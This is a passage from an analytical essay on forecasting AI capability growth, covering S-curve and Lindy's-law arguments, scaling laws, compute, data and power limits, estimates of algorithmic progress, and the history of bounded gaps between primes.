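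The single S-curve has therefore failed as a forecast. Growth could still slow, because an S-curve with a later inflection point and a much higher ceiling would fit all the measurements so far.

A stricter method would have exposed the problem earlier. Epoch AI used one to compare eight possible curves. It fitted each curve to early data, measured its errors on later models, added one more observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their accuracy over the following six months. On METR's horizons and two other measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models forecast best, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. On a fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line did best. None of the eight curves levelled off, so the study did not test an S-curve directly.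 Ge, Bastani and Bastani themselves call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

### An inflection point depends on the unit

The choice of unit affects where an S-curve bends, although it makes no difference to a forecast from a straight line. A ceiling could apply to the horizon in hours or to an ability score that rises by one unit each time the horizon doubles.

If the ability score follows an S-curve that levels off after the horizon has doubled 14 times, the inflection point comes after seven doublings. The horizon can then still double seven more times, growing 128-fold. When the horizon itself, measured in hours, follows an S-curve, it has only one doubling left at the inflection point. Saying that capability has passed its inflection point therefore means little without naming the unit. The levelling-off curve in Moss's analysis has its ceiling on ability, so the failure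 of a 200-minute ceiling on the horizon does not count against it.

The horizon may have no ceiling. Kwa and colleagues observe that a system able to do everything an expert can, at the required success rate, would have an infinite horizon, because it would succeed at tasks of any length. If anyone builds such a system, the horizon will at some point grow faster than exponentially, even if progress in underlying skill is slowing.

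A bend could also come from the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks may include more stretches like the one from two to 30 minutes, where difficulty for AI hardly rises, or stretches where it rises unusually quickly. Where difficulty rises quickly, the horizon would grow slowly even if the models improved at a constant pace, and this slowdown could easily be mistaken for an inflection point.

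### Two S-curves multiplied together

The paper by Ge, Bastani and Bastani also has a more elaborate model, in which capability is the product of a base-model curve and a reasoning curve. The base curve, which represents what a language model gains from ordinary training, has its inflection point in November 2024, two months after OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. The reasoning curve has its inflection point in June 2026. On this account, reasoning training became the main source of growth just as gains from ordinary training were slowing, so the combined curve looked like an uninterrupted exponential.

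The two-curve model is more plausible than a single S-curve, because a major new method arrived in 2024 and the trend steepened. It is also harder to test, because its projections stay close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and only then level off. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay of May 2026, Scott Alexander put the paper at the top of Astral Codex Ten's "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", because the next model did not follow the predicted path. That was a fair criticism of the single S-curve, but the plateau predicted by the two-curve model was still in the future.

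The evidence since then counts against the two-curve model, though not decisively. The reported doubling time in late 2026 was 3.6 months, which does not look like a plateau. But METR had moved to a new set of tasks by then, so comparing these results with horizons from the first half of the year is less reliable than the comparison that ruled out the 200-minute ceiling.

There was also little data for dating the second inflection point. In February 2026 it was still four months away, and reasoning models had existed for only 17 months. The ceiling of the reasoning curve was hard to estimate at that stage, as any curve's ceiling is before its inflection point.

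Ge, Bastani and Bastani acknowledge that they have not validated their assumption that the two kinds of capability multiply. They also acknowledge that their model leaves out other sources of progress, such as better data and network designs, because the developers of the leading models publish too little about them. They say they aim to show how fragile the existing exponential forecasts are, and they offer no rigorous forecast of their own. The paper partly achieves this aim, because METR's data up to early 2026 could not rule out a plateau soon afterwards. But the stronger claim in its title, that capabilities are not increasing exponentially, does not follow from this.

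### The theorem about a product of S-curves

The paper supports its account with a theorem about any number of S-curves. Let σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) be the standard logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 with its inflection point at x = 0. The theorem concerns the product of k copies with evenly spaced inflection points:

f(x) = σ(x − a) × σ(x − 2a) × … × σ(x − ka)

Here x is time in suitable units and a is the gap between successive inflection points, which must be large enough to keep the curves distinct. Well before its inflection point, each factor is close to an exponential, σ(x − ia) ≈ e^(x − ia). Well after it, the factor is close to 1 and contributes no further growth.

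For k = 3, this gives four stages:

1. Before the first inflection point all three factors are growing, so f ≈ e^(x − a) × e^(x − 2a) × e^(x − 3a) = e^(3x − 6a). The growth rate is 3.
2. Between the first and second inflection points, the first factor is close to 1 and f ≈ e^(2x − 5a). The growth rate is 2.
3. Between the second and third, f ≈ e^(x − 3a), and the growth rate is 1.
4. After the third, f is close to 1 and growth has stopped.

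If each factor on its own doubles once a year at first, the stages look like this:

| Stage | Factors still growing | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first inflection point | 3 | 8-fold | 4 months |
| Between the first and second | 2 | 4-fold | 6 months |
| Between the second and third | 1 | 2-fold | 12 months |
| After the third | 0 | none | none |

The real transitions are gradual. At its inflection point, a factor is still growing at half its initial rate, so when the first factor reaches that point, the product is growing about 5.7-fold a year, partway through its slowdown from eightfold to fourfold. The proof replaces the approximations with upper and lower bounds on f. On a logarithmic scale, these bounds get steadily flatter once the first factor begins to level off, roughly following a parabola.

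The theorem is correct, but the plateau follows from its assumptions. The number of factors, k, is fixed at the start and every factor has a ceiling, so the product must have a ceiling too. All the factors grow from the beginning, including those for methods nobody has invented yet. A new method can never raise the growth rate in this model, because its factor was already contributing as much as it ever would. The acceleration that Epoch AI found around the time of the first reasoning models does not fit that pattern. Ge, Bastani and Bastani leave it to people who know the field to judge whether to expect another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

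### How repeated bursts can add up to exponential growth

Suppose instead that a new method arrives every T months. Each one quickly multiplies capability by a factor c and then produces no further improvement.

1. After n methods, capability has grown by a factor of c^n.
2. After t months, n = t/T, so capability has grown by a factor of c^(t/T).
3. The doubling time d is the time in which this factor reaches 2, so c^(d/T) = 2.
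4. Taking logarithms gives d = T × ln 2 / ln c.

If a new method arrives every 12 months and each one multiplies capability by eight, the doubling time is 12 × ln 2 / ln 8 = 4 months. The gains from each method follow an S-curve, but total capability grows exponentially as long as such methods keep arriving at this rate.

The bursts may not be visible in METR's chart. Suppose that each year's eightfold gain comes entirely in the first six months. Capability then doubles every two months for half the year and stalls for the other half. On a logarithmic scale this is a staircase, but a straight line through the middle of it is never wrong by more than a factor of about 1.7. METR's usual error for a single horizon is larger, a factor of two, so a straight line in its chart is compatible with progress that comes entirely in bursts.

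For the argument from mathematics to predict a slowdown, then, new ideas must come less often or achieve less. Either change lengthens the doubling time:

- If new methods arrive every 24 months instead of every 12, the doubling time rises from four months to eight.
- If they still arrive every 12 months but multiply capability by four instead of eight, it rises to six months.
- If each wait is twice as long as the one before (12 months, then 24, then 48), growth is no longer exponential. After t months capability has grown by a factor of about (1 + t/12)³. This never reaches a plateau, but in ten years it gives about 1,300-fold growth, compared with a billionfold at the original pace.

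Forecasts are much more sensitive to a change in the doubling time than to an error in measuring the horizon. Kwa and colleagues started from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and a doubling time of 218 days, and projected a horizon of one working month (167 hours) about 4.8 years after o1's release. Doubling the doubling time would add another 4.8 years. If METR's tasks made every horizon look twice as long as it should, correcting the error would add only about seven months. Kwa and colleagues also suggested that the fast growth since 2024 may have come from training models to carry out long sequences of actions, and that this could be a one-time gain that runs out once researchers have made the easy improvements. On balance, though, they expected such training to speed up the trend.

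The air speed record shows that a series of S-curves can end for non-technical reasons. In Astral Codex Ten's account, three or four generations of engines raised the record, each improving until it reached its limits and a better technology replaced it. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough economic or political reason to build the next generation. Forecasters could not have learned this from a curve fitted to the earlier records.

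### Using the age of a trend to predict how long it will last

Alexander proposes using Lindy's law when nobody understands the process behind a trend. Under this law, a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Alexander dates the start of AI's rapid progress to 2019, which made the trend seven years old in 2026, and concludes that it should last about another seven years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two.

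The 22% comes from a short calculation:

1. Suppose that we observe the trend at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has passed, u, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.
2. If the trend has lasted A years so far, its total length is A/u, and the time remaining is A/u − A.
3. This remainder is longer than x years when u is less than A / (A + x), so the probability of lasting at least x more years is A / (A + x).
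4. With A = 7 and x = 2, the probability is 7/9, or 78%. The chance of an earlier end is 22%.

The median of this distribution is seven more years. The mean is infinite, because the formula leaves a substantial chance of extremely long lifetimes. The middle 90% runs from about four months to 133 years, so the distribution is little help in predicting any particular date.

The essay assumes a Pareto distribution of lifetimes, in which the probability of lasting at least x more years is (A / (A + x))^q for some exponent q. The calculation above uses q = 1. If "on average" means that the expected remaining life is seven years, q has to be 2. The median remaining life then falls to 2.9 years, and the chance of an end within two years rises to 40%. The essay gives no evidence for either value of q and says it is unclear what the assumption means for AI.

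The starting date matters just as much. The essay's rule depends on the time since a trend last changed shape. Several measures sped up in September 2024 with the first reasoning model, so the trend was arguably only 20 months old at the time of the essay.

| Assumption | Median time remaining | Chance of ending within two years | Chance of lasting at least five more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age seven years, q = 1 | 7 years | 22% | 58% |
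| Age seven years, q = 2 | 2.9 years | 40% | 34% |
| Age 20 months, q = 1 | 20 months | 55% | 25% |
| Constant risk, average life of five years | 3.5 years | 33% | 37% |

The last row uses the invented five-year average from the earlier example of a burst that is equally likely to end at any moment. In that case, the trend's age doesn't help predict when it will end. Under Lindy's law, the risk of ending falls as the trend gets older, while for things that wear out, such as people, the risk rises with age. Lindy's law suits things without a natural expiry date, such as books that remain in print. Exponential growth in AI may be something that wears out, since it uses up money, electricity and easy improvements. Nobody has shown that the lifetimes of exponential trends follow a Pareto distribution.

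The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People don't ask how long a trend will last until it is impressive enough to attract attention, and nobody knows whether that tends to happen early or late in the trend's life. The essay also counts any change in the trend's shape as an end. The acceleration of 2024 would have counted, so even a high probability of an end within two years doesn't mean a slowdown is likely.

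Lindy's law is still useful against overconfident predictions that an exponential is about to level off. Every exponential must level off eventually, but that alone is no reason to expect it now. The essay lists UN projections of birth rates and official forecasts of solar power that repeatedly predicted a levelling-off too soon. These examples were chosen because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. But they support the essay's argument that anyone who predicts an imminent plateau should explain what will cause it.

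The same demand applies to anyone who predicts many more years of growth. Alexander treats Lindy's law only as a fallback for people who distrust detailed models of AI progress. Some causes of this growth are understood well enough to study directly, including the cost of data centres and how fast developers can build them. According to Astral Codex Ten, forecasters who study these causes think developers can keep expanding at the current rate for another few years.

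## What has produced the gains: compute, data and new methods

Language models will keep improving at their recent rate only if the causes of that improvement continue. Developers have trained models using more computing power and more text, and have found methods that make better use of both. The comparison with mathematics applies mainly to the methods, because they are the part that depends on ideas.

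### What extra compute buys

Developers can estimate how well a large model will predict text before they train it. They train a series of smaller models, record the errors and fit a formula called a scaling law. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, gives its usual form:

L(N, D) = L∞ + A N^(−α) + B D^(−β)

L is the loss, the model's average prediction error. N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. L∞ is the error that no model can remove, because the next word of a text is never fully predictable. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from experiments.

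Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. If developers increase N and D in the best proportion, the law can be written in terms of compute, C:

L(C) = L∞ + k C^(−γ)

The term k C^(−γ) is the reducible error. If γ is 0.05, using ten times the compute multiplies this error by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

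Toby Ord argued in January 2025 that added compute brings a very poor return. The exponent of 0.05 comes from OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, which plotted error against compute on logarithmic axes, making a shallow curve look steep. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before, which at that exponent cuts the error by only 19%. In most fields, Ord says, people would take such a rise in the resources needed as a sign that an approach was failing. Better methods reduce the compute needed for any given error, but in Ord's view they don't change the exponent, so each further improvement still requires multiplying the compute.

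Later studies found larger exponents, partly because they subtracted L∞ before fitting the curve, which OpenAI had not done. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent of 0.093, measured on small models. It also cites 0.154 from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which used different data.

| Exponent | Cut in reducible error from ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve the error |
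|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | 1,000,000 times as much |
| 0.093 | 19% | 1,700 times as much |
| 0.154 | 30% | 90 times as much |

Even the largest of these exponents means steeply diminishing returns. The main reply to Ord is that a small drop in average error can bring a large gain in ability. Williamson gives the example of a missing symbol in a proof from a geometry textbook. Any mathematician can guess that the symbol stands for a point, but only someone who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be nearly sure which point. Suppose one token in 100 is like this, and the probability a model gives to the right token rises from 1/16 to nearly 1. The model's error on these tokens falls by about 4 bits, which lowers its average error by about 0.04 bits. If the average was 1 bit, that is a drop of only 4%, although the model has learned to follow the proof.

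OpenAI's figures fit this reply. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by the company's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gives the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model with a loss of about 0.76, 23% lower than GPT-3.5's, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The lower loss does not explain all of the gains, because OpenAI also introduced reasoning training during this period.

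Ord is right about how much compute it takes to reduce error, and also accepts that a model's financial value may rise much faster than its error falls. But if each improvement requires several times as much compute as the last, steady progress from compute alone requires exponential growth in compute, which cannot go on forever.

### How long the inputs can keep growing

The compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, according to a 2024 estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use. Figures from Anthropic suggest that the leading models no longer need such growth. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of OpenAI's 2020 paper, published the company's loss figures on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The post also discloses that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced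 the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this total includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models used "considerably less".

Ord puts the training compute of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4, whereas three years of 4.1-fold annual growth would have brought the increase to 69 times. A commenter on backslashN's post thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. Even so, developers could build capable models with far less compute than the old trend implied.

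If developers did return to 4.1-fold yearly growth, they could run short of data, power, money or time.

The demand for data grows more slowly than compute. The Chinchilla study found that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion, so the data needed grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the data must slightly more than double each year, growing 34-fold in five years. People do not write new text nearly that fast. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the growth of training sets may already be pushing developers towards lower-quality text. Developers can filter their text better or train on text generated by models, though generating it takes compute.

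Power demand would grow faster. The first one-gigawatt data-centre campuses for a single AI company, such as OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas, were planned for 2026. If chips become 1.4 times as efficient each year, the pace of Moore's law, and training runs take no longer than now, compute growth of 4.1-fold a year would multiply the power used by a training run by 2.9 each year. After four years, that power would rise from one gigawatt to 70, about 15% of average electricity use in the United States.

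The available spending figures are rougher. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, combines figures from several market-research firms and shows yearly spending on AI research and development rising from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. This is about 37% a year, much slower than the growth in compute. Cheaper chips and spending a larger share of the budget on the biggest training runs can account for part of the difference, but that share cannot exceed 100%. Yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6 while spending rose, which El Louadi interprets as diminishing returns. This is weak evidence, because gains must shrink as scores approach 100%.

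Developers cannot gain much by making training runs longer, because they choose their methods at the start of a run and those methods are old by the end. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of g each year, a run lasting T years finishes with methods that need g^T times as much compute as the newest ones.

1. For a fixed finishing date, a longer run does more computing in proportion to T.
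2. It must also start earlier, with methods worse by a factor of g^T.
3. The value of the run is therefore proportional to T / g^T, which is greatest when T = 1 / ln g.
4. If g is 6, the best length is 0.56 years, or just under seven months.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) notes that outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. Extending them to seven months would roughly double the compute, a one-time gain.

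These limits apply to the size of a single training run. If developers can improve on the best existing models with runs below 10^26 operations, they may not reach these limits soon. Power and money still limit the total compute a company can use for research, including experiments and failed runs.

That total matters because researchers use compute to find better methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker build this assumption into their model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). Because METR's time horizon and training compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the horizon's growth must be proportional to compute growth. If compute growth slowed from 4.1-fold to twofold a year, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale, a horizon that had doubled every four months would double every eight.

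If this model is applied to the size of single training runs, it does not fit the evidence from 2026. The reported doubling time fell to 3.6 months while most new Claude models stayed below 10^26 operations. The model could still hold for a company's total compute, which may have grown much faster than the compute used in its individual runs.

### How fast methods and data have improved

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance. If 2026 methods need one sixth of the compute that 2025 methods needed, algorithmic progress is sixfold a year.

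*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that pre-training algorithms improved 2.8-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) put scores from many benchmarks on a single capability scale and estimated a faster rate of about sixfold a year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure. It estimates that the least compute any model had used to reach a given capability, counting all stages of training, fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods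 with a lot of compute, so any efficient model that later matched them would look like a huge advance.

The table shows how much of the total gain would come from better methods under each estimate if training compute also grew 4.1-fold a year. For example, sixfold progress in methods combined with 4.1-fold growth in compute is equivalent to using 24.6 times as much compute, and methods account for ln 6 / ln 24.6, or 56%, of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

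| Estimate | Algorithmic progress per year | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8-fold | 42% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 56% |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 66–74% |

*My picture of the present in AI* puts the share at perhaps 60% or 80%. At companies whose training runs were no longer growing 4.1-fold a year, the share in 2026 was probably higher than the table shows.

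Kaplan agrees that better methods, more than larger training runs, have driven the growth in capability in recent years, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post. Kaplan also says that training compute is now a much poorer guide to a model's ability than the model's loss is. But Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and model-written training data. A shortage of compute could therefore slow progress even if single training runs did not get larger.

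Much of what these estimates call algorithmic progress may be better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public training method and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models with combinations of the two. With a budget of 10^19 operations, they found that better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and settings made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is much slower than the other estimates, perhaps because the models were small and the experiment left out reinforcement learning.

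Figures in the 机器之心 report show that reinforcement learning has raised ability, as measured by Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with almost no change in loss. The two companies measured loss on different text, so their losses cannot be compared.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
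| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's 22-point gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, which measures error in predicting text, the capability score rose 52% as fast as the best score among all downloadable reasoning models (95% interval 35% to 75%). About half of the recent progress therefore came from something other than better text prediction. This may not hold for the most advanced models, whose developers publish much less about them.

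Some of the remainder could come from letting models compute for longer before they answer, which raises the cost of every answer. If most progress came from this, rising costs would soon limit it. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that most recent gains probably don't depend on unsustainable increases of this kind. A reader's comment on the post suggests testing this by checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks is doubling faster than the time horizon.

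### A few large ideas or many small ones

The comparison with mathematics depends on how many ideas these gains required. Progress that relies on a few large ideas can stall between them, while progress from many small improvements is steadier.

Gundlach and colleagues make the best-documented case that the gains came mainly from a few large ideas. They looked for the source of the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. In one set of experiments, they changed the components of a small transformer one at a time and measured how much compute each change saved. Most saved less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the separate savings came to 21.7-fold over an LSTM, the leading kind of language model before the transformer, but the improvements saved only 7.9-fold when combined in one model. Multiplying separately measured savings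 can therefore exaggerate their combined effect.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, with up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's error fell faster as compute increased, so its advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to a typical 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations gave these results:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
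| From LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and data (Chinchilla) | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

On these figures, two changes produced 88% of the gain. One of them, the Chinchilla result, was hardly a new idea. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes it as the correction of a single mistake, because developers had followed the 2020 scaling paper and trained their models on too little data. The other, the transformer, combined several ideas, including attention, a way for the network to weigh the relevance of earlier words, which researchers had introduced for machine translation three years before.

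The transformer's growing advantage also affects how algorithmic progress appears over time:

1. Suppose that the reducible error is a C^(−p) for an LSTM and b C^(−q) for a transformer, with q greater than p.
2. An LSTM matches a transformer trained with compute C if its own compute, C′, satisfies a C′^(−p) = b C^(−q).
3. Solving for C′ gives C′ = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p).
4. The transformer's gain in efficiency is C′/C, which is proportional to C^(q/p − 1).

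The gain therefore grows whenever developers use more compute, even if nobody has a new idea. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that with compute growing 4.1-fold a year, recent mixture-of-experts transformers, which run only part of the network for each token, gain 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs. Their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about twofold. The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on which older design is used as the baseline.

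This weakens the burst argument in one respect, because an idea from 2017 can keep producing gains for years. It also means that those gains depend on growing compute. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress, and that researchers might never notice a good idea if it works only at a scale too large for them to test.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that the distortion is small in practice, because AI companies probably compare each model's methods with those they used a few months or a year earlier. In Davidson's hypothetical example, the 2026 methods appear 3.3 times as efficient as the 2025 methods with 2026 compute, and 2.5 times as efficient with 2025 compute. Most of the improvement would then remain even if compute stopped growing.

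An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme model to illustrate how gains from new methods can depend on scale. In the model, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Doubling A alone changes nothing, but doubling both raises capability to 400. The paper accepts the finding of Gundlach and colleagues, but suggests that the large gains may have depended on scale because researchers expected compute to grow and so developed methods for large training runs. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that work at a fixed scale.

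The 88% figure is less certain than the general finding. The experiments used models far smaller than those of 2023, so the 352-fold gain is a long extrapolation. Researchers also know less about tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tested the historical record for changing exponents and found almost no sign of them. Their study covered many more real models, but those models differed in many ways at once, whereas Gundlach and colleagues compared designs under controlled conditions.

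The total also leaves out better data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. If better data added the 12-fold gain that Patel and Han measured, the two large changes would still account for most of the total gain, about 68% instead of 88%. This adjustment is rough because the two studies cover different years and scales.

Reasoning training is the other candidate for a large idea. A 2025 estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues equates its effect to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although reasoning models cost more to run. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster that October. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September, five months after the change in the index, so the dates do not fit this explanation exactly.

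In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist observes that the overall speed-up in 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor of about two, but only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reasoning training. If so, the apparent continuing acceleration across the industry is partly the result of companies adopting the same idea at different times, and the acceleration will not repeat without another idea of that size.

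The nanoGPT speedrun suggests that many small ideas can add up to a large gain. In this public contest, which began in May 2024, participants try to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed level of error in the shortest time on a fixed set of chips. An early tally found that they had cut the time 15-fold with 21 innovations, which affected almost every part of the model and its training code. If all 21 had contributed equally, each would have cut the time by about 12%. The 15-fold figure is the effect of all the changes working together, rather than a product of gains measured separately.

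Large ideas have continued to appear well into the contest, among many smaller ones. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, a summary of a post on the contest, calls the third record a breakthrough. That record came from Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters. Another deep idea, a change to the attention mechanism called Paired Head Attention, produced the 58th record.

The contest shows that small improvements can add up to a large gain without a change of basic design, but it cannot show how much they matter in the largest models. The speedrun model is tiny by current standards, and an improvement that saves time there may save little in a model thousands of times larger. Because the scale is fixed, the contest also leaves out any method that helps only with more compute, as the transformer did. The contestants began with a transformer, so their gains do not include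 the largest change that Gundlach and colleagues found. The record also omits failed ideas, so it does not show how much work each success took or whether successes are becoming harder to find.

The evidence suggests that a few changes account for most of the long-run gain and many smaller ones add the rest. The split depends on the size of the training run. For very small runs, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain since 2012 at only about 76-fold, and roughly half of it on a logarithmic scale comes from better data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs. For the largest runs, the transformer accounts for most of the gain.

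A sudden jump in progress can come from many small ideas rather than one large one. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain of METR find that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. gw attributes this to OpenAI failing to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixing the problem and applying two years of ordinary improvements at once. If so, the rapid fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

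Anthropic's figures partly support this explanation. The loss of its models fell by 0.029 in the 22 months to April 2026, and by 0.013 from then to the autumn release of Fable 5.2, its best public model. The later rate is at most about twice the earlier one, a much smaller speed-up than OpenAI's. But the loss of Anthropic's unreleased models fell by another 0.013 between August and November, so a backlog at one company may not explain all of the recent speed-up.

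## How mathematics has advanced: case histories

The argument from bursts assumes that mathematicians prove many results soon after a new idea and few until the next one. Research on gaps between prime numbers seems to fit this pattern well, because it has advanced in steps that can be dated since 2013, but a shortage of ideas does not fully explain why that progress stopped. Other famous results took decades of gradual work.

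### Bounded gaps between primes

Prime numbers, which are divisible only by themselves and 1, become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a million, about one number in 14 is prime, and near 10^100 about one in 230. Yet pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 17 and 19, keep appearing. According to the twin prime conjecture, there are infinitely many such pairs. Before 2013, nobody could prove even the weaker claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most some fixed number, however large.

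In May 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70 million apart. Mathematicians then set about lowering the number. Their proofs, like Zhang's, follow this outline:

1. Choose a pattern of k whole numbers, such as 0, 2, 6, and consider its copies n, n + 2, n + 6 all along the number line. Divisibility must not rule the pattern out. The pattern 0, 2, 4 fails because one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always a multiple of 3.
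2. Give each n a weight that tends to be large when the numbers in its copy are likely to be prime.
3. Calculate the weighted average number of primes in a copy. If it is greater than 1, some copy must contain at least two primes.
4. If this remains true however far along the number line one looks, infinitely many pairs of primes are no further apart than the width of the pattern.

A pattern with more numbers makes the average easier to raise above 1, but it is also wider. Progress means managing with fewer numbers.

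| Date | Work | Numbers in the pattern | Bound | Fall from the previous bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Zhang | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 | |
| July 2013 | First group project | 632 | 4,680 | 15,000-fold |
| November 2013 | Maynard | 105 | 600 | 7.8-fold |
| April 2014 | Second group project | 50 | 246 | 2.4-fold |
| August 2026 | Stadlmann | 49 | 240 | 1.03-fold |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | 40 | 186 | 1.29-fold |

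The group projects were part of Polymath, a series of open online collaborations. The first group project made Zhang's argument more efficient. Its wiki, *Bounded gaps between primes*, lists a bound of 42,342,924 on 1 June 2013 and one of 4,788,240 on 4 June, a ninefold fall in three days. The project stopped at 4,680. If the bound had kept falling ninefold every three days, it would have reached 2 by about 24 June, which would have proved the twin prime conjecture.

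The next large drop in the bound needed a new idea. In late 2013 James Maynard and Terence Tao independently found a proof of Zhang's result that *Bounded gaps between primes* (Green, 2014) calls much simpler. Maynard's weights depended on the divisors of each number in a copy separately, rather than on the divisors of their product, as earlier weights had. This made Zhang's hardest theorem unnecessary. A second group project refined the new method and lowered the bound to 246, where it stayed for twelve years.

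So within a year there were two bursts of progress, each of which began with an idea whose consequences a group then worked out. But the sizes of the falls in the bound are a poor guide to their importance. Zhang's proof mattered most because it gave the first finite bound, and the 15,000-fold fall that followed was mostly refinement.

### Why the bound stood still for twelve years

Part of the obstacle was mathematical. To calculate the average in step 3, mathematicians need to know that primes are spread evenly among remainders. Among large primes, for example, those that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5 are about as common as those that leave 2. For primes near x, a theorem from 1965 guarantees this evenness, on average, for divisors up to about the square root of x. Charton, Hong and colleagues explain in *A new bound for small gaps between primes* that better weights require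 larger divisors, for which no such general guarantee exists. Zhang had proved a version of the guarantee for some larger divisors, mainly those with only small prime factors. In 2014 the second group found that, for pairs of primes, the loss from this restriction outweighed the gain from using larger divisors.

Stadlmann (2026), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, found a way to use both results at once. This lowered the bound from 246 to 240, the smallest improvement possible, because the narrowest usable pattern of 49 numbers has a width of 240. The calculation was smaller than the one behind 246 but still took days. Stadlmann presents the result as a proof of concept and expects that the method could do better with more time and computing power.

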